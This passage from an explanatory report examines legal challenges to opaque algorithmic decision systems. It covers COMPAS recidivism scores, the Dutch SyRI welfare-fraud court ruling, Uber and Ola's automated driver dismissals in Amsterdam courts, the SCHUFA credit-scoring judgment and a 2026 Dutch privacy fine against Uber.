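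Both sides were also counting arrests and charges, which depend on policing as well as behavior. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* gives a numerical example of two groups with the same 3% rate of violence. Because one group is policed more heavily, more of its nonviolent people have the risk factors the tool uses. A flag that is right more than half the time in the less-policed group is right only 11% of the time in the other. If something similar happened in Broward, some of the measured difference in reoffending between Black and white defendants comes from policing.

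### People, simple rules and the hidden formula

The Wisconsin court defended risk scores partly as an improvement on intuition. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested that comparison with the Broward data by giving untrained volunteers short descriptions of defendants and asking who would reoffend. Individual volunteers were right 63% of the time, pooled answers 67% and COMPAS 65%, according to Wikipedia's *COMPAS (software)*. About 45% of the defendants had reoffended, so predicting that none would reoffend would have been right about 55% of the time. Dressel and Farid also matched COMPAS's accuracy with a formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions.

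A 2020 paper found that algorithms predicted rearrest better than people did, Scientific American reported, though researchers on the earlier study contested the result. Dressel and Farid had told volunteers after each case whether they were right, and the algorithms' advantage was clearest without such feedback. Sentencing judges seldom learn how their predictions turned out, so the 2020 result is probably the better guide to a courtroom. It supports using some formula, but the two-factor result makes it hard to argue that the formula has to be secret.

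Much of the formula was public. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026) lists the five inputs to the violence score: history of violence, history of breaking supervision conditions, problems with work and education, current age, and age at first arrest. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), the score is a weighted sum of these inputs. Only the weights are undisclosed. The Wisconsin court's description of the scores did not mention work and education, or how much age might count.

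In 2020 Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker tried to reconstruct the scores from the Broward records. They concluded that age did not enter the general score in the simple way Northpointe had described, and that once they allowed for this, the score did not necessarily depend on race. They also found many people with long criminal records and low scores, and suspected errors in the tool's input data. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), however, reports racial bias in the same data, using three methods designed to isolate the effect of race. Outsiders have studied these records for a decade and still disagree about how the formula uses them. Disclosing the weights would settle at least part of the argument.

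### The missing Wisconsin test

The court warned that COMPAS compared defendants with a national sample. That was true of Loomis's score but already out of date for new ones. Wisconsin switched to its own comparison groups on 25 January 2016, almost six months before the ruling, under a Department of Corrections memo issued that month, *COMPAS Wisconsin norming*. The main group contained 76,776 Wisconsin assessments. The memo also says that the software would compare men only with men and women only with women, which supports the State's account of how gender entered the scores, at least for later defendants.

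The department's files also answered the defense expert's question about the comparison population. *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, a draft report from the department, describes the national group as 7,381 people assessed in 2004 and 2005 in New York, Michigan, Ohio, Georgia, Wyoming and California, but the 2016 memo lists Virginia and Massachusetts in place of Ohio and Georgia. Neither list includes Wisconsin. When scored against this mixed group, Wisconsin's probationers received lower scores and its prisoners received higher ones.

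A new comparison group determines how high a raw score must be to earn an 8, but a validation study is needed to show whether people with an 8 reoffend more than people with a 5. *Validation of the Wisconsin Department of Corrections Risk Assessment Instrument* (Eisenberg, Bryl and Fabelo, 2009), which the state commissioned, tested Wisconsin's previous tool, which nobody had validated since 1984. In March 2017 Hoy told the council that a COMPAS validation was under way and that researchers were still seeking arrest data.

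The department does not appear to have published a result. Its *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2025) counts 29,181 COMPAS assessments in the year to June 2025. The nearest thing to a local test is an undergraduate thesis, Loudermilk Bhatia's *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism* (2024). It found that people in Wisconsin with higher COMPAS levels returned to prison more often, and it called for rigorous outside validation. Return to prison is a weak measure of accuracy here because the department uses the COMPAS level to set supervision and respond to violations, so a high score can help bring about the outcome it predicts.

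### What a test of the outputs could have shown

A court can learn a good deal about a score's accuracy without seeing its formula if someone compares past scores with what happened to the people afterwards. ProPublica, a news organization, made such a comparison. Severson's draft study compared COMPAS classifications with misconduct records for 40,170 jail bookings in New Mexico without access to the weights. By January 2016, Wisconsin and its counties had completed more than 250,000 assessments over four years, many of them old enough for a two-year follow-up.

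An appeals court does not usually gather evidence itself, but the justices could have sent the case back to the trial court with specific questions. They could have asked how many Wisconsin offenders rated high risk for violence committed a violent offense, what the false positive rates were for Black and white offenders, and whether COMPAS did better than age and previous convictions alone. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) also proposes checking whether a score tracks reoffending more closely than it tracks being under 25 or being Black, which requires only the algorithm's outputs.

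The same data could have tested the competing accounts of gender. If men reoffended more often than women with the same score, the State's account was probably right.

The court would have had to choose carefully how to measure reoffending. Among people released from Wisconsin's prisons in the year to June 2021, 52.8% were rearrested within three years but only 36.7% were convicted again, so a score could look well calibrated against rearrests and far too high against convictions. The length of follow-up matters too. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) tracked the time to rearrest in Broward and found racial disparities among people with similar scores that emerged only over longer periods. People in prison have little chance to reoffend outside, so the test would mostly measure the score's accuracy for people whom judges had released.

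Even a careful test would not have told Loomis whether his own score contained a mistake. To check that, he would have needed the inputs and the weights, or at least a way to rerun the software with a corrected answer.

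## What happens when a government refuses to show its model?

The Dutch State lost the SyRI case on 5 February 2020 without showing the judges how the system picked people for fraud investigations. The judges therefore could not determine whether SyRI was biased or inaccurate. They ruled that the State had not justified intruding on private life with a system that nobody outside the government could check. In Wisconsin, a similar lack of information had worked against Eric Loomis, who had to prove that the judge had used his score improperly.

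### From linked records to a risk report

SyRI followed earlier projects in which Dutch officials looked for welfare fraud by comparing records. In Waterproof, which began in 2005, they checked the living arrangements of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities against water companies' consumption figures. The SyRI rules of 2014 allowed 17 categories of data, among them work, taxes, property, debts, education and health insurance. The Hague District Court (2020, para. 6.98) found it hard to imagine any personal data the list left out.

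Paragraphs 4.19 to 4.32 set out the procedure. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, applied to the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment and specified the indicators and risk model they wanted to use. Once the Minister agreed, they sent their files to the Benefits Intelligence Agency, a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities. The agency merged the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes (pseudonymization). It stored the link between codes and people in a separate key file.

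Software then compared the coded records with every indicator in the risk model and produced a list of potential hits. The agency decoded those records, sent them to the Minister and had four weeks to destroy its remaining project files. Analysts at the Social Affairs and Employment Inspectorate read the decoded records and decided which people were worth investigating. The Minister sent risk reports on those people to the participating bodies, and the police and prosecutors could also request them. The bodies later told the Minister what they had found, and the analysts could use the results to adjust the model.

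The State described the model only in outline (paragraph 6.89). Each indicator carried points based on several factors, including its rarity, with rarer indicators carrying more. A case could become a potential hit only if its total reached a cut-off fixed in advance. The State did not disclose the indicators in use, their points or the cut-off.

The score sheet below is invented. It shows a woman on welfare in a system with a cut-off of 8 points.

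| Invented indicator | Points | What the records show | What is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low water use | 2 | Yes | Yes, she often stays with her sick mother |
| Several vehicles registered in a short time | 3 | Yes | No, she sold one and the register is out of date |
| Housing benefit claimed for a different address | 7 | Yes | No, the benefits office has not processed her move |
| Sharp rise in bank balance | 6 | No | No |
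| Total | | 12 | 2 |

The model flags a benefits claimant at 12 points. If she proves she sold the car, her total falls to 9 and she is still over the cut-off. If she proves she moved, it falls to 5 and the flag disappears. Without knowing the points, she cannot tell which proof is worth finding, or argue that 7 points is too many for a delay at a benefits office.

People assessed by SyRI knew even less than Loomis, who at least had a report with 21 answers that he could compare with his own history. They did not know what the indicators were or which of their records the agency had used. The law did not require anyone to tell them about a risk report, so they might learn of it only if an investigator contacted them.

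### Decision tree or deep learning

The claimants called SyRI a dragnet that linked the files of large groups of people at random, and said it used deep learning and data mining, which means searching large data sets for patterns. They relied partly on the Council of State, which had described SyRI as in line with deep learning and self-learning systems. The State replied that SyRI only compared existing facts to find discrepancies, using a simple decision tree. A person can check whether each step of a decision tree makes sense, so the State's version would have been much easier to defend.

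The judges found in paragraph 6.49 that they could not assess whether the State's description was correct, because the State had disclosed neither the model nor the indicators and had offered no other information that the court could verify. The judges called this "a deliberate choice of the State".

The court still assumed that SyRI was not using deep learning or data mining (paragraph 6.51). It also assumed that officials were not deriving new risk profiles from the linked files, though it admitted in paragraph 6.53 that it could not verify this.

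The judges decided the matter on the text of the law. Its definition of a risk model did not exclude deep learning, data mining or predictive analysis, and officials could adjust the model after each project or develop new ones. The judges therefore considered these possibilities when they assessed how serious the intrusion was. The State's description of its model mattered less as a result, because even if it was true in 2019, officials could still have replaced the model in 2021.

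In paragraph 6.50, the judges rejected one of the claimants' arguments, that the data collection was random, because the law contained a complete, though long, list of permitted categories.

### The balance under Article 8

Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life. Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the State then had to show that the interference had a basis in law, served a legitimate aim and was necessary in a democratic society. Necessity requires a pressing social need and a fair balance between that need and the interference.

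In paragraph 6.76, the judges accepted that the scale of fraud justified legislation. The State put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between half a billion and one billion euros, and the claimants did not contest the figures. The claimants argued that SyRI's projects had produced nothing, but the judges replied that a government need not prove beforehand that such an instrument works. This was generous to the State, since a 2018 report on the project in Capelle aan den IJssel, near Rotterdam, had concluded that SyRI produced no insights beyond those investigators had already gained by other methods.

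The State lost the balancing test because the judges found the legislation "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". Nobody could check how the decision tree worked. People with a risk report therefore had no good way to contest it, and others could not know whether the government had been right to process their data.

The amount of data was a separate problem. Each public body judged whether its own files were necessary for a project, but no independent reviewer considered the combined set before the agency linked it. The steering group that advised the Minister consisted of organizations with an interest in catching fraud, including the Inspectorate, whose analysts also made the final selection. The State had carried out one data protection impact assessment, a formal study of privacy risks, when it drafted the law, but it could not adequately explain why it did none for the individual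 projects.

The State pointed to earlier rulings in which the Central Appeals Tribunal, a Dutch appeal court for social security disputes, had accepted the linking of files to select people for inspection. The judges answered in paragraph 6.102 that those cases involved limited data sets and risk profiles that the government had justified with objective criteria. The judges might well have accepted a smaller system with a documented reason for each indicator.

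In paragraph 6.95, the judges concluded that the law failed because it offered neither insight into the model nor "further legal safeguards" in its place, so the conclusion does not make disclosure compulsory. They did not list such safeguards, but their criticisms suggest an independent check before each project and an assessment of its privacy risks.

The judges did not decide whether a risk report is an automated decision (paragraph 6.60), whether the law was clear enough for citizens to foresee its effects, or whether it breached any specific article of the GDPR.

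### The unseen validation and the risk of discrimination

The State assured the court that the Inspectorate had validated its risk models and that the indicators had worked in practice. The judges could not check either claim (paragraph 6.90). By then the Inspectorate had validated only one model, for a "neighborhood-oriented approach", and its own analysts would go on to use that model's results.

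The missing validation mattered because the model gave more points to rarer indicators, and rarity is a poor sign of fraud. Suppose that one household in a hundred claims housing benefit for a different address, and that this is equally common among honest and dishonest claimants. The indicator would earn many points but would not help an inspector find fraud. Only a comparison with the results of past investigations can show whether an indicator is more common among people who commit fraud.

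The judges also could not rule out discrimination. The claimants argued that using SyRI only in poor neighborhoods would confirm the suspicion that had led officials there. Philip Alston, the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, supported them in an amicus brief, which is unusual in a Dutch court according to IAPP's *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*. For example, if 5% of households in each of two neighborhoods have some irregularity, and inspectors check 400 households in the first and 40 in the second, they will find about 20 cases in the first and 2 in the second. A data protection officer made the same point in an internal document, quoted in an investigation of Dutch municipalities by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2024): "We will find fraud here because we have looked".

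The State confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts". The judges held in paragraph 6.93 that this was not unlawful in itself. But because SyRI used so much data, along with risk profiles, they saw a real risk that it would link people to fraud because of low income or an immigrant background. They could not tell whether the safeguards were enough to prevent this. Analysts checked for wrongly flagged people, but the State kept their method secret too, so the judges gave this check little weight.

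### Would disclosure help people cheat?

The judges recorded the State's fear that citizens would change their behavior if they knew the model, but did not discuss whether this justified secrecy. A commentary from the University of Antwerp argues that the government must reveal some indicators to prevent discrimination, but that revealing all of them could help organized criminal groups, which the commentary holds responsible for most social security fraud in the EU.

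How much a cheat gains from knowing an indicator depends on the indicator. A person who claims to live alone at an address but lives elsewhere could defeat a check on water use by leaving a tap running. A bank account that the tax office already knows about is harder to hide, and someone who declares it to the welfare office has stopped committing the fraud. Points and cut-offs are more sensitive than the indicators, because they would show a careful fraudster how many warning signs they could trigger without being flagged.

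The government had also weakened its own case when it introduced the SyRI bill. It gave parliament examples of warning signs, such as a bank balance that grows exponentially in a year or several lock-up garages rented in one neighborhood, and anyone who wanted to avoid those signs could read about them.

The State could have given the court a validation report comparing the fraud rate among flagged people with the rate among people whom inspectors picked at random. Such a report need not name any indicator, so it would not have helped anyone to cheat. The fear of gaming is a fair reason to keep the cut-off from the public, but it does not explain why the State gave the judges no figures on how well the model worked.

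### A ruling on a system the judges never saw

The court could strike down the SyRI rules without examining the system or knowing any of its indicators, because the claimants had asked it to test the legislation. European human rights law requires such legislation to protect people against arbitrary use. The judges applied *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), in which the European Court of Human Rights held that laws on collecting and storing personal data need clear rules and minimum safeguards. If they had insisted on evidence of actual harm, any government could have protected its system by refusing to disclose it.

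The result also did not depend on the possibility of deep learning. In paragraph 6.91, the judges cited the Council of State's warning that analyzing large data sets can lead to discrimination whether or not deep learning is used.

Because the court decided the case this way, nobody learned whether SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone, or whom. The judges refused to order the data destroyed, partly because that question depended on individual circumstances. The State could also have rebuilt the same model under better rules, and the judges did not say whether that would have been a good idea.

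### The projects that continued

Because the government did not appeal, no higher court tested the reasoning. State Secretary Tamara van Ark explained the decision in a letter to parliament of 23 April 2020 (Rijksoverheid, *Kamerbrief naar aanleiding van vonnis rechter inzake SyRI*, 2020). She wrote that the government did not appeal partly because SyRI had not proved efficient or effective. No SyRI projects were running, and she would not consider new requests. She wanted to develop a new instrument with better privacy safeguards.

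The claimants' supporters reported in Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory* that other public bodies had also reacted, with the Dutch employment agency reviewing its internal fraud systems and many municipal councils beginning to question local systems similar to SyRI.

Van Ark's letter also said that the National Intervention Teams Steering Group, the partnership of agencies behind SyRI, should continue its regular work. In 2022 the radio program Argos and Lighthouse Reports revealed what that work involved. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction*, the partnership had singled out dozens of low-income neighborhoods for data-driven profiling. Its lists of risk indicators included having a partner abroad and, for single mothers, giving birth while on welfare. Some project plans mentioned a risk model that the national benefits authorities used to flag suspicious addresses.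 The reporters confirmed that this was the algorithm from the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud.

The SyRI claimants saw this as a slightly adapted version of the system they had defeated. The judges had struck down the provisions on SyRI, but in paragraph 6.110 they found no breach in section 64 of the same act, which lets public bodies pool data to fight fraud and is the legal basis for the partnership's work.

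In a letter of 20 November 2023, printed in Tweede Kamer's *Misbruik en oneigenlijk gebruik op het gebied van belastingen, sociale zekerheid* (2023), the ministers wrote that the partners would start no new neighborhood projects until they had finished a new privacy assessment, but that existing projects would continue. Lighthouse Reports overstated this in 2024 when it wrote that the government had announced a halt to all neighborhood projects.

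A year later the responsible minister reported the results of an outside review in a follow-up letter, Tweede Kamer (2024). The reviewers found that staff were well aware of the risk of discrimination but that the partnership had not done enough to prevent it, and had no way to monitor whether its criteria were selecting too many people from certain groups. By then the last neighborhood projects had ended, and the minister promised to start no new ones while the partnership worked on the recommendations. The review is the best evidence that the judges' concern was justified. The judges had written that they could not tell whether the government was controlling the risk of discrimination, and the review showed that the agencies involved could not tell either, more than four years after the ruling.

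### The data-sharing law of 2024

Parliament passed a broader data-sharing law in June 2024, the Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (Data Processing by Partnerships Act). It took effect on 1 March 2025 and covers four existing partnerships that deal with organized crime, money laundering, and complex care and safety problems, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). Some partners may be private companies. Computable reports that the trade union FNV and the National Client Participation Council, which had both opposed SyRI in court, also opposed this law.

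The *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (Staatsblad, 2024) addresses several of the Hague court's criticisms. Under Article 1.9, a partnership that analyzes data automatically must give the public an accessible explanation of the patterns and indicators or other logic behind the analysis. It may not use algorithms whose results people cannot follow and check. A person must examine whether each result was produced carefully before the partnership passes it on. The act also requires periodic privacy audits, with copies to the data protection authority, and a committee that advises on whether new kinds of processing are lawful.

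This is also a practical answer to the gaming objection. Lawmakers decided that partnerships fighting organized crime, where the fear of tipping off suspects is strongest, can explain their indicators in public. However, a partnership may omit feedback on its effectiveness from its annual report if publication would seriously endanger its aims, and this is the information an outsider would most need to judge whether the analysis works. The act also does not apply to the welfare fraud teams that used SyRI.

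### What outsiders found in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Nobody has published SyRI's model, so the best evidence on what such secrecy can hide comes from another system. From 2017 the city of Rotterdam used a machine learning model to help choose which welfare recipients to re-examine. It gave a risk score to each of about 30,000 people, according to a WIRED story carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city paused the model in 2021 after outside auditors found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data could lead to biased results. The city's entry in the national algorithm register, *Reexamining benefit recipients*, gives February 2022 as the model's end date.

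Reporters later obtained the code, the model file and the training data, partly by luck. Feathers (2023) wrote in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that officials had sent key information by accident and that most municipalities disclose less. The model's inputs included whether a person played sports and how many times they had emailed the city. Experts told Lighthouse Reports (2023) that the model performed little better than random selection.

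These findings show that Rotterdam used a nearly useless model for about four years, so an official assurance that a model works, like the one the State gave in The Hague, is weak evidence on its own. They do not show that SyRI was equally poor, because Rotterdam's model learned its patterns from data, whereas the State described SyRI as a fixed set of rules.

Amsterdam was more open about its model, Smart Check. The model used 15 data points to identify welfare applications that might need further investigation, according to the Municipality of Amsterdam. The city tested it for bias and asked welfare recipients for feedback on the design. It then ran a pilot on real applications and found that the system was still neither fair nor effective, according to a story on the Pulitzer Center's website. When reporters filed a public records request, the city gave them several versions of Smart Check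 and data on how the model had assessed applicants.

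## How do courts tell whether a machine or a person made the decision?

On 24 February 2021, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber had used software alone to dismiss six drivers. On 11 March, it ruled that Uber employees had decided to remove four others. The judges did not examine the software in either case. They relied on the drivers' account in the first, which Uber did not come to court to contest, and on Uber's account in the second, which the drivers did not dispute.

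The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those that software makes alone, so a company has far fewer obligations to its drivers if it can point to a human reviewer. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal later asked Uber what its reviewers had done, and Uber could not answer satisfactorily.

### The rulings of early 2021

The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) brought the February case for six drivers. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021), Uber's systems had linked one dismissal to irregular trips and another to software for manipulating the driver app. Uber gave the drivers no further explanation or right to appeal. The court ordered Uber to reinstate all six and pay €150,000 in fines and compensation, according to ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021).

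Dutch judges grant an undefended claim unless it looks unlawful or unfounded, so this judgment is weak evidence of how Uber worked. When the order became public in April, Uber said it had learned of the case only the week before, because the union's lawyers had not followed proper procedure. It said it would contest the judgment. It is unclear what happened to the order after that.

In the March case, the court accepted Uber's account that two employees of its risk team had to agree before it removed a driver. Uber's software automatically blocked some drivers' access as soon as it found a sign of fraud, but the court held that a temporary block had no lasting effect and so did not affect drivers significantly enough for Article 22 to apply.

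Ola lost on the same day because no employee took part when its system deducted money from drivers for invalid rides. The finding required little investigation, since Ola had no human reviewer. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said in a statement published by ADCU that no court had previously found that ride-hailing drivers were subject to automated decisions under Article 22.

### What Uber could not show on appeal

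The drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal issued three judgments. ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:796 concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for fraud. The judgment ending in 793 dealt with other Uber systems, and the one ending in 804 dealt with Ola's.

Uber described its procedure in more detail this time. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software called ERAF first looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and then two members of the risk team made the decision. Internal protocols required these employees to analyze facts and circumstances beyond the software's information to confirm or rule out fraud. The team worked in Kraków, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the case.

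This was an account of what employees were supposed to do. The judges wanted to know what they had done, and concluded that Uber had not shown that their part was "much more than a purely symbolic act". They found several things missing:

- Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions on drivers 1, 2 and 4.
- Nothing showed that Uber had contacted those three drivers or given them an opportunity to state their side.
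- The court had no examples or numbers of cases in which the risk team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent.

The court concluded that software alone had decided to deactivate the three drivers and that Uber had breached Article 22. The last paragraph of WageIndicator's summary reports the opposite result, which appears to be the 2021 outcome. That result contradicts the reasoning in the same summary and the accounts by BDK Advokati and Fountain Court Chambers, whose member Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer.

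Driver 3 lost because the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened. Uber said it had held a personal interview with this driver before the deactivation, and the driver did not dispute it. Uber's message to driver 3 had also described the conduct behind the decision, while the other three messages gave no specifics.

An interview is better evidence than a protocol because it shows that somebody at Uber dealt with the individual case. But it does not show that the interviewer had the power to change the result, which meaningful human review requires. The court required only that Uber's statement be plausible, because nobody had challenged it.

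### Who had to prove it

After the 2021 rulings, the drivers' organizations complained that the court had made drivers show they were subject to automated decisions before they could demand transparency, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*. The complaint was fair, because a driver who has received only a message about "fraud" needs the information to prove that he is entitled to it.

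The appeal judges eased this problem. Zwenneblog (2023), a set of Dutch lecture slides on data access claims, asks whether judgment 793 partly reversed the burden of proof, which normally falls on the side that relies on a fact. A more modest explanation is that Dutch courts expect a party that denies a claim to do so with specifics, especially if it alone holds the facts. In the deactivation case the judges held that Uber had not sufficiently disputed that it had profiled the three drivers. They applied the rule on undisputed facts against Uber, which had won the case under that rule in 2021.

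Uber could have met this demand without disclosing how ERAF worked, but a count of how often its employees overruled the software would not have been enough. Suppose ERAF flags 1,000 drivers and is wrong about 100 of them. Careful employees who catch 90 of the mistakes and clear no real fraudsters will confirm 910 flags, or 91%. If they confirm 99%, they have caught at most ten of the mistakes. But if the software is wrong about only ten drivers in 1,000, careful employees would confirm 99% of the flags. A judge who knows only the confirmation rate therefore cannot tell whether the employees checked the flags carefully.

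A company can test how well its employees catch false flags by mixing in some that it knows to be false and counting how many they reject. The same test would show whether requiring two employees to agree catches more false flags. Two employees who each miss 20% of false flags will both miss only 4% if they judge independently, but close to 20% if the second usually follows the first.

### Ride matching, fares, ratings and Ola's scores

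The parties disputed whether the decisions of Uber's fare-setting and driver-matching systems significantly affect drivers, which is the other condition of Article 22. Uber did not argue that employees approve each fare or choose a driver for each ride.

Uber's "batched matching" system groups nearby passengers and drivers and pairs them. In 2021 the district court accepted that this probably had some influence on drivers' work, but not that the effect was significant. The drivers won on appeal. Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), a statement from the organization that supported the drivers, reports that Uber had to disclose how it uses automated decisions and worker profiles to allocate work. The appeal court had the better view because, although a single ride is worth little, the system distributes all the rides a driver gets through Uber.

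Under "upfront pricing", Uber's software sets the price before the ride begins. The court ordered Uber to explain how it uses drivers' personal data and profiles in setting pay and prices, according to Worker Info Exchange.

The drivers also asked how Uber determined their average ratings, according to WageIndicator. The more serious question of whether low ratings alone could end a driver's work came up later, in the Dutch regulator's investigation.

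**Ola's fraud probability score** estimates how likely a driver is to commit fraud. In 2021 the court ordered Ola to hand over the data behind the score, but did not find that Ola made automated decisions based on it. In judgment 804, Ola also had to give drivers meaningful information about how it used the score in automated decisions on pay and the allocation of rides.

Ola also kept a profile of each driver's earnings, and the two rulings treated it the same way as the fraud score. Worker Info Exchange says the companies had to show drivers the internal profiles and evaluative tags they kept on them.

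In *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), a note on the three judgments, Metikoš (2023) sets out what the court required companies to disclose. Under paragraph 3.28 of judgment 793, a company must disclose the factors it took into account and their respective weight "at an aggregated level". Under paragraph 3.48 of judgment 804, the information must be complete enough for the person to understand the reasons for the decision. The court did not ask for the formulas. Ola could presumably satisfy the first requirement by explaining that canceled rides count for much more than detours in its fraud score. To understand the decision, a driver would still need to know that his own cancellations had raised his score.

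The court held that this right covers only decisions that software makes alone. Metikoš disagrees, arguing that Article 15 leaves room for a wider right because it requires information about the logic "at least in those cases". In 2020 the Austrian data protection authority had granted a request for this information even though the decision was not fully automated. Metikoš concedes that the article is badly worded and that the court's reading is understandable.

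The narrow reading has the awkward consequence that a company can reduce what it must explain about its software by adding an interview, even if the software's flag is the only reason for holding one. Because a person had probably intervened in driver 3's case, the driver lost under Article 22 and also failed to show that Uber had wrongly refused the request for information.

### Why the trade secret defense failed

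Uber argued that the information contained trade secrets about its fraud detection, and that explaining the process would allow drivers to evade it and competitors to copy it. Northpointe and the Dutch State gave the same reasons for their own secrecy. Uber relied on an exception in Article 15 that protects the rights of others, but the court rejected its argument on two grounds.

The first was that the exception limits only a person's right to a copy of their data, not the separate right to know about automated decisions and the logic behind them. The second came from the Dutch act implementing the GDPR. That act lets a company refuse a request if refusing is necessary and proportionate to protect others' rights. According to Metikoš, the court held that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, because the companies could give partial information and still protect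 their secrets. Fountain Court Chambers reports that the judges also weighed the secrecy against the harm that unexplained dismissals and penalties do to drivers.

In Wisconsin, the court let Northpointe's claim to secrecy stand, and Loomis had to argue his case without the secret information. In Amsterdam, the company had to justify each piece of information it withheld. The law explains much of this difference, since no statute gave Loomis a right to the logic behind his score.

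In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not given two of the drivers, from the UK and Portugal, meaningful information about their dismissals, despite the earlier order. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. The union also reports that the judge questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information to protect its business interests.

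The court found Uber's explanation to a third driver sufficient because it included the reasons the software had flagged the account for possible fraud. The dispute was about these flags, which start the process, not the employees' later checks. If Uber had described only the checks, the other two drivers would not have learned why it had suspected them.

### When the score is already the decision

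The EU Court of Justice approached the question of human involvement differently in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, C-634/21, decided on 7 December 2023, eight months after the Amsterdam appeal rulings. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the result to lenders. After a lender refused one applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act, and the applicant took the authority to court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU court.

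The EU court interpreted "decision" in Article 22 broadly, so that it can include calculating a score. It relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that a poor score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. It concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to grant, refuse or end a contract.

The court mainly wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, an applicant could not get an explanation from anyone. The lender did not know how the score worked, and the agency, which did know, would not have made a decision that it had to explain.

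The Amsterdam judges asked whether Uber's reviewers had done anything that mattered, while the EU court in SCHUFA asked how strongly the score determines the outcome. A score can strongly determine the outcome even if the employees are conscientious. A loan officer may spend an hour on each file and still refuse nearly everyone with a low score. The SCHUFA test is easier to apply to records, because a judge can compare how often lenders refuse people just below and just above a given score. By contrast, Chief Justice Roggensack's distinction in *Loomis* between considering a score and relying on it depended on how one judge had phrased his reasons.

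The ruling leaves some uncertainty about cases like Uber's. The court did not say how strong the influence has to be. A lender that refuses 97% of low scorers clearly meets the test, but one that refuses 60% may not. SCHUFA and the lenders were also separate companies, whereas Uber runs both the software and the risk team. Uber can therefore explain the flag, and the gap that worried the court does not arise in the same way. A driver in driver 3's position could still argue that the flag was the real decision if Uber almost always removed the drivers it had flagged and interviewed. To win, the driver would need Uber's figures, as the drivers did in 2023.

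### The regulator's findings on 2018 to 2022

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers. It was the second-largest fine under European privacy law, according to *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The case began in 2020, when the human rights association Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The AP took it over because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. It fined both the Dutch company and its American parent, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

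The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers' accounts temporarily if they detected possible fraud or customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the systems deactivated the account permanently. The Dutch regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. It says that Uber has since stopped the violations.

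The regulator and the district court disagree about temporary suspensions. In 2021 the court accepted that the suspensions were automatic but considered them too short to matter. The regulator treated them as unlawful because drivers lost their Uber income while suspended. The regulator's position is more convincing for a driver who is locked out for weeks and has a car to pay for. An automatic suspension of an hour during a fraud check would be much harder to call significant, so the right answer depends partly on how long the suspensions lasted.

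The Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whom Uber had permanently removed for fraud, while the regulator found fully automated permanent removals for low ratings. In fraud cases, the regulator's published summary describes only the temporary suspensions as automatic. This is compatible with Uber's statement that employees became involved before it permanently removed a driver for fraud, though it does not show that their involvement was meaningful, which the court had doubted. The fine is therefore evidence of a second kind of automated removal, but it does not independently confirm the 2023 ruling.

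Uber argues that the fine is disproportionate and says that 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. If those were the only people affected, the fine would come to about €6.5 million per driver. But the count of 126 covers only one year and one reason for removal, and it excludes temporary suspensions. The regulator has not published the total number of drivers affected. Uber told DutchNews that it no longer permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone.

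Uber's appeal is pending. In deciding it, judges may have a regulator's own investigation of what the software did. In 2021 and 2023, they had to choose between the parties' descriptions.

### The 2026 claim over pay

The foundation WIE International has since sued Uber on behalf of drivers in seven countries, including the Netherlands, France and the UK. Its *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* (extract from a summons in a collective action) argues that Uber's software makes unlawful automated decisions each time it sets a driver's pay or offers a ride. It also alleges that Uber trained its algorithms on drivers' data without a legal basis. The foundation wants Uber to stop these practices, destroy the data and compensate everyone who has driven for it in those countries since 1 December 2020.

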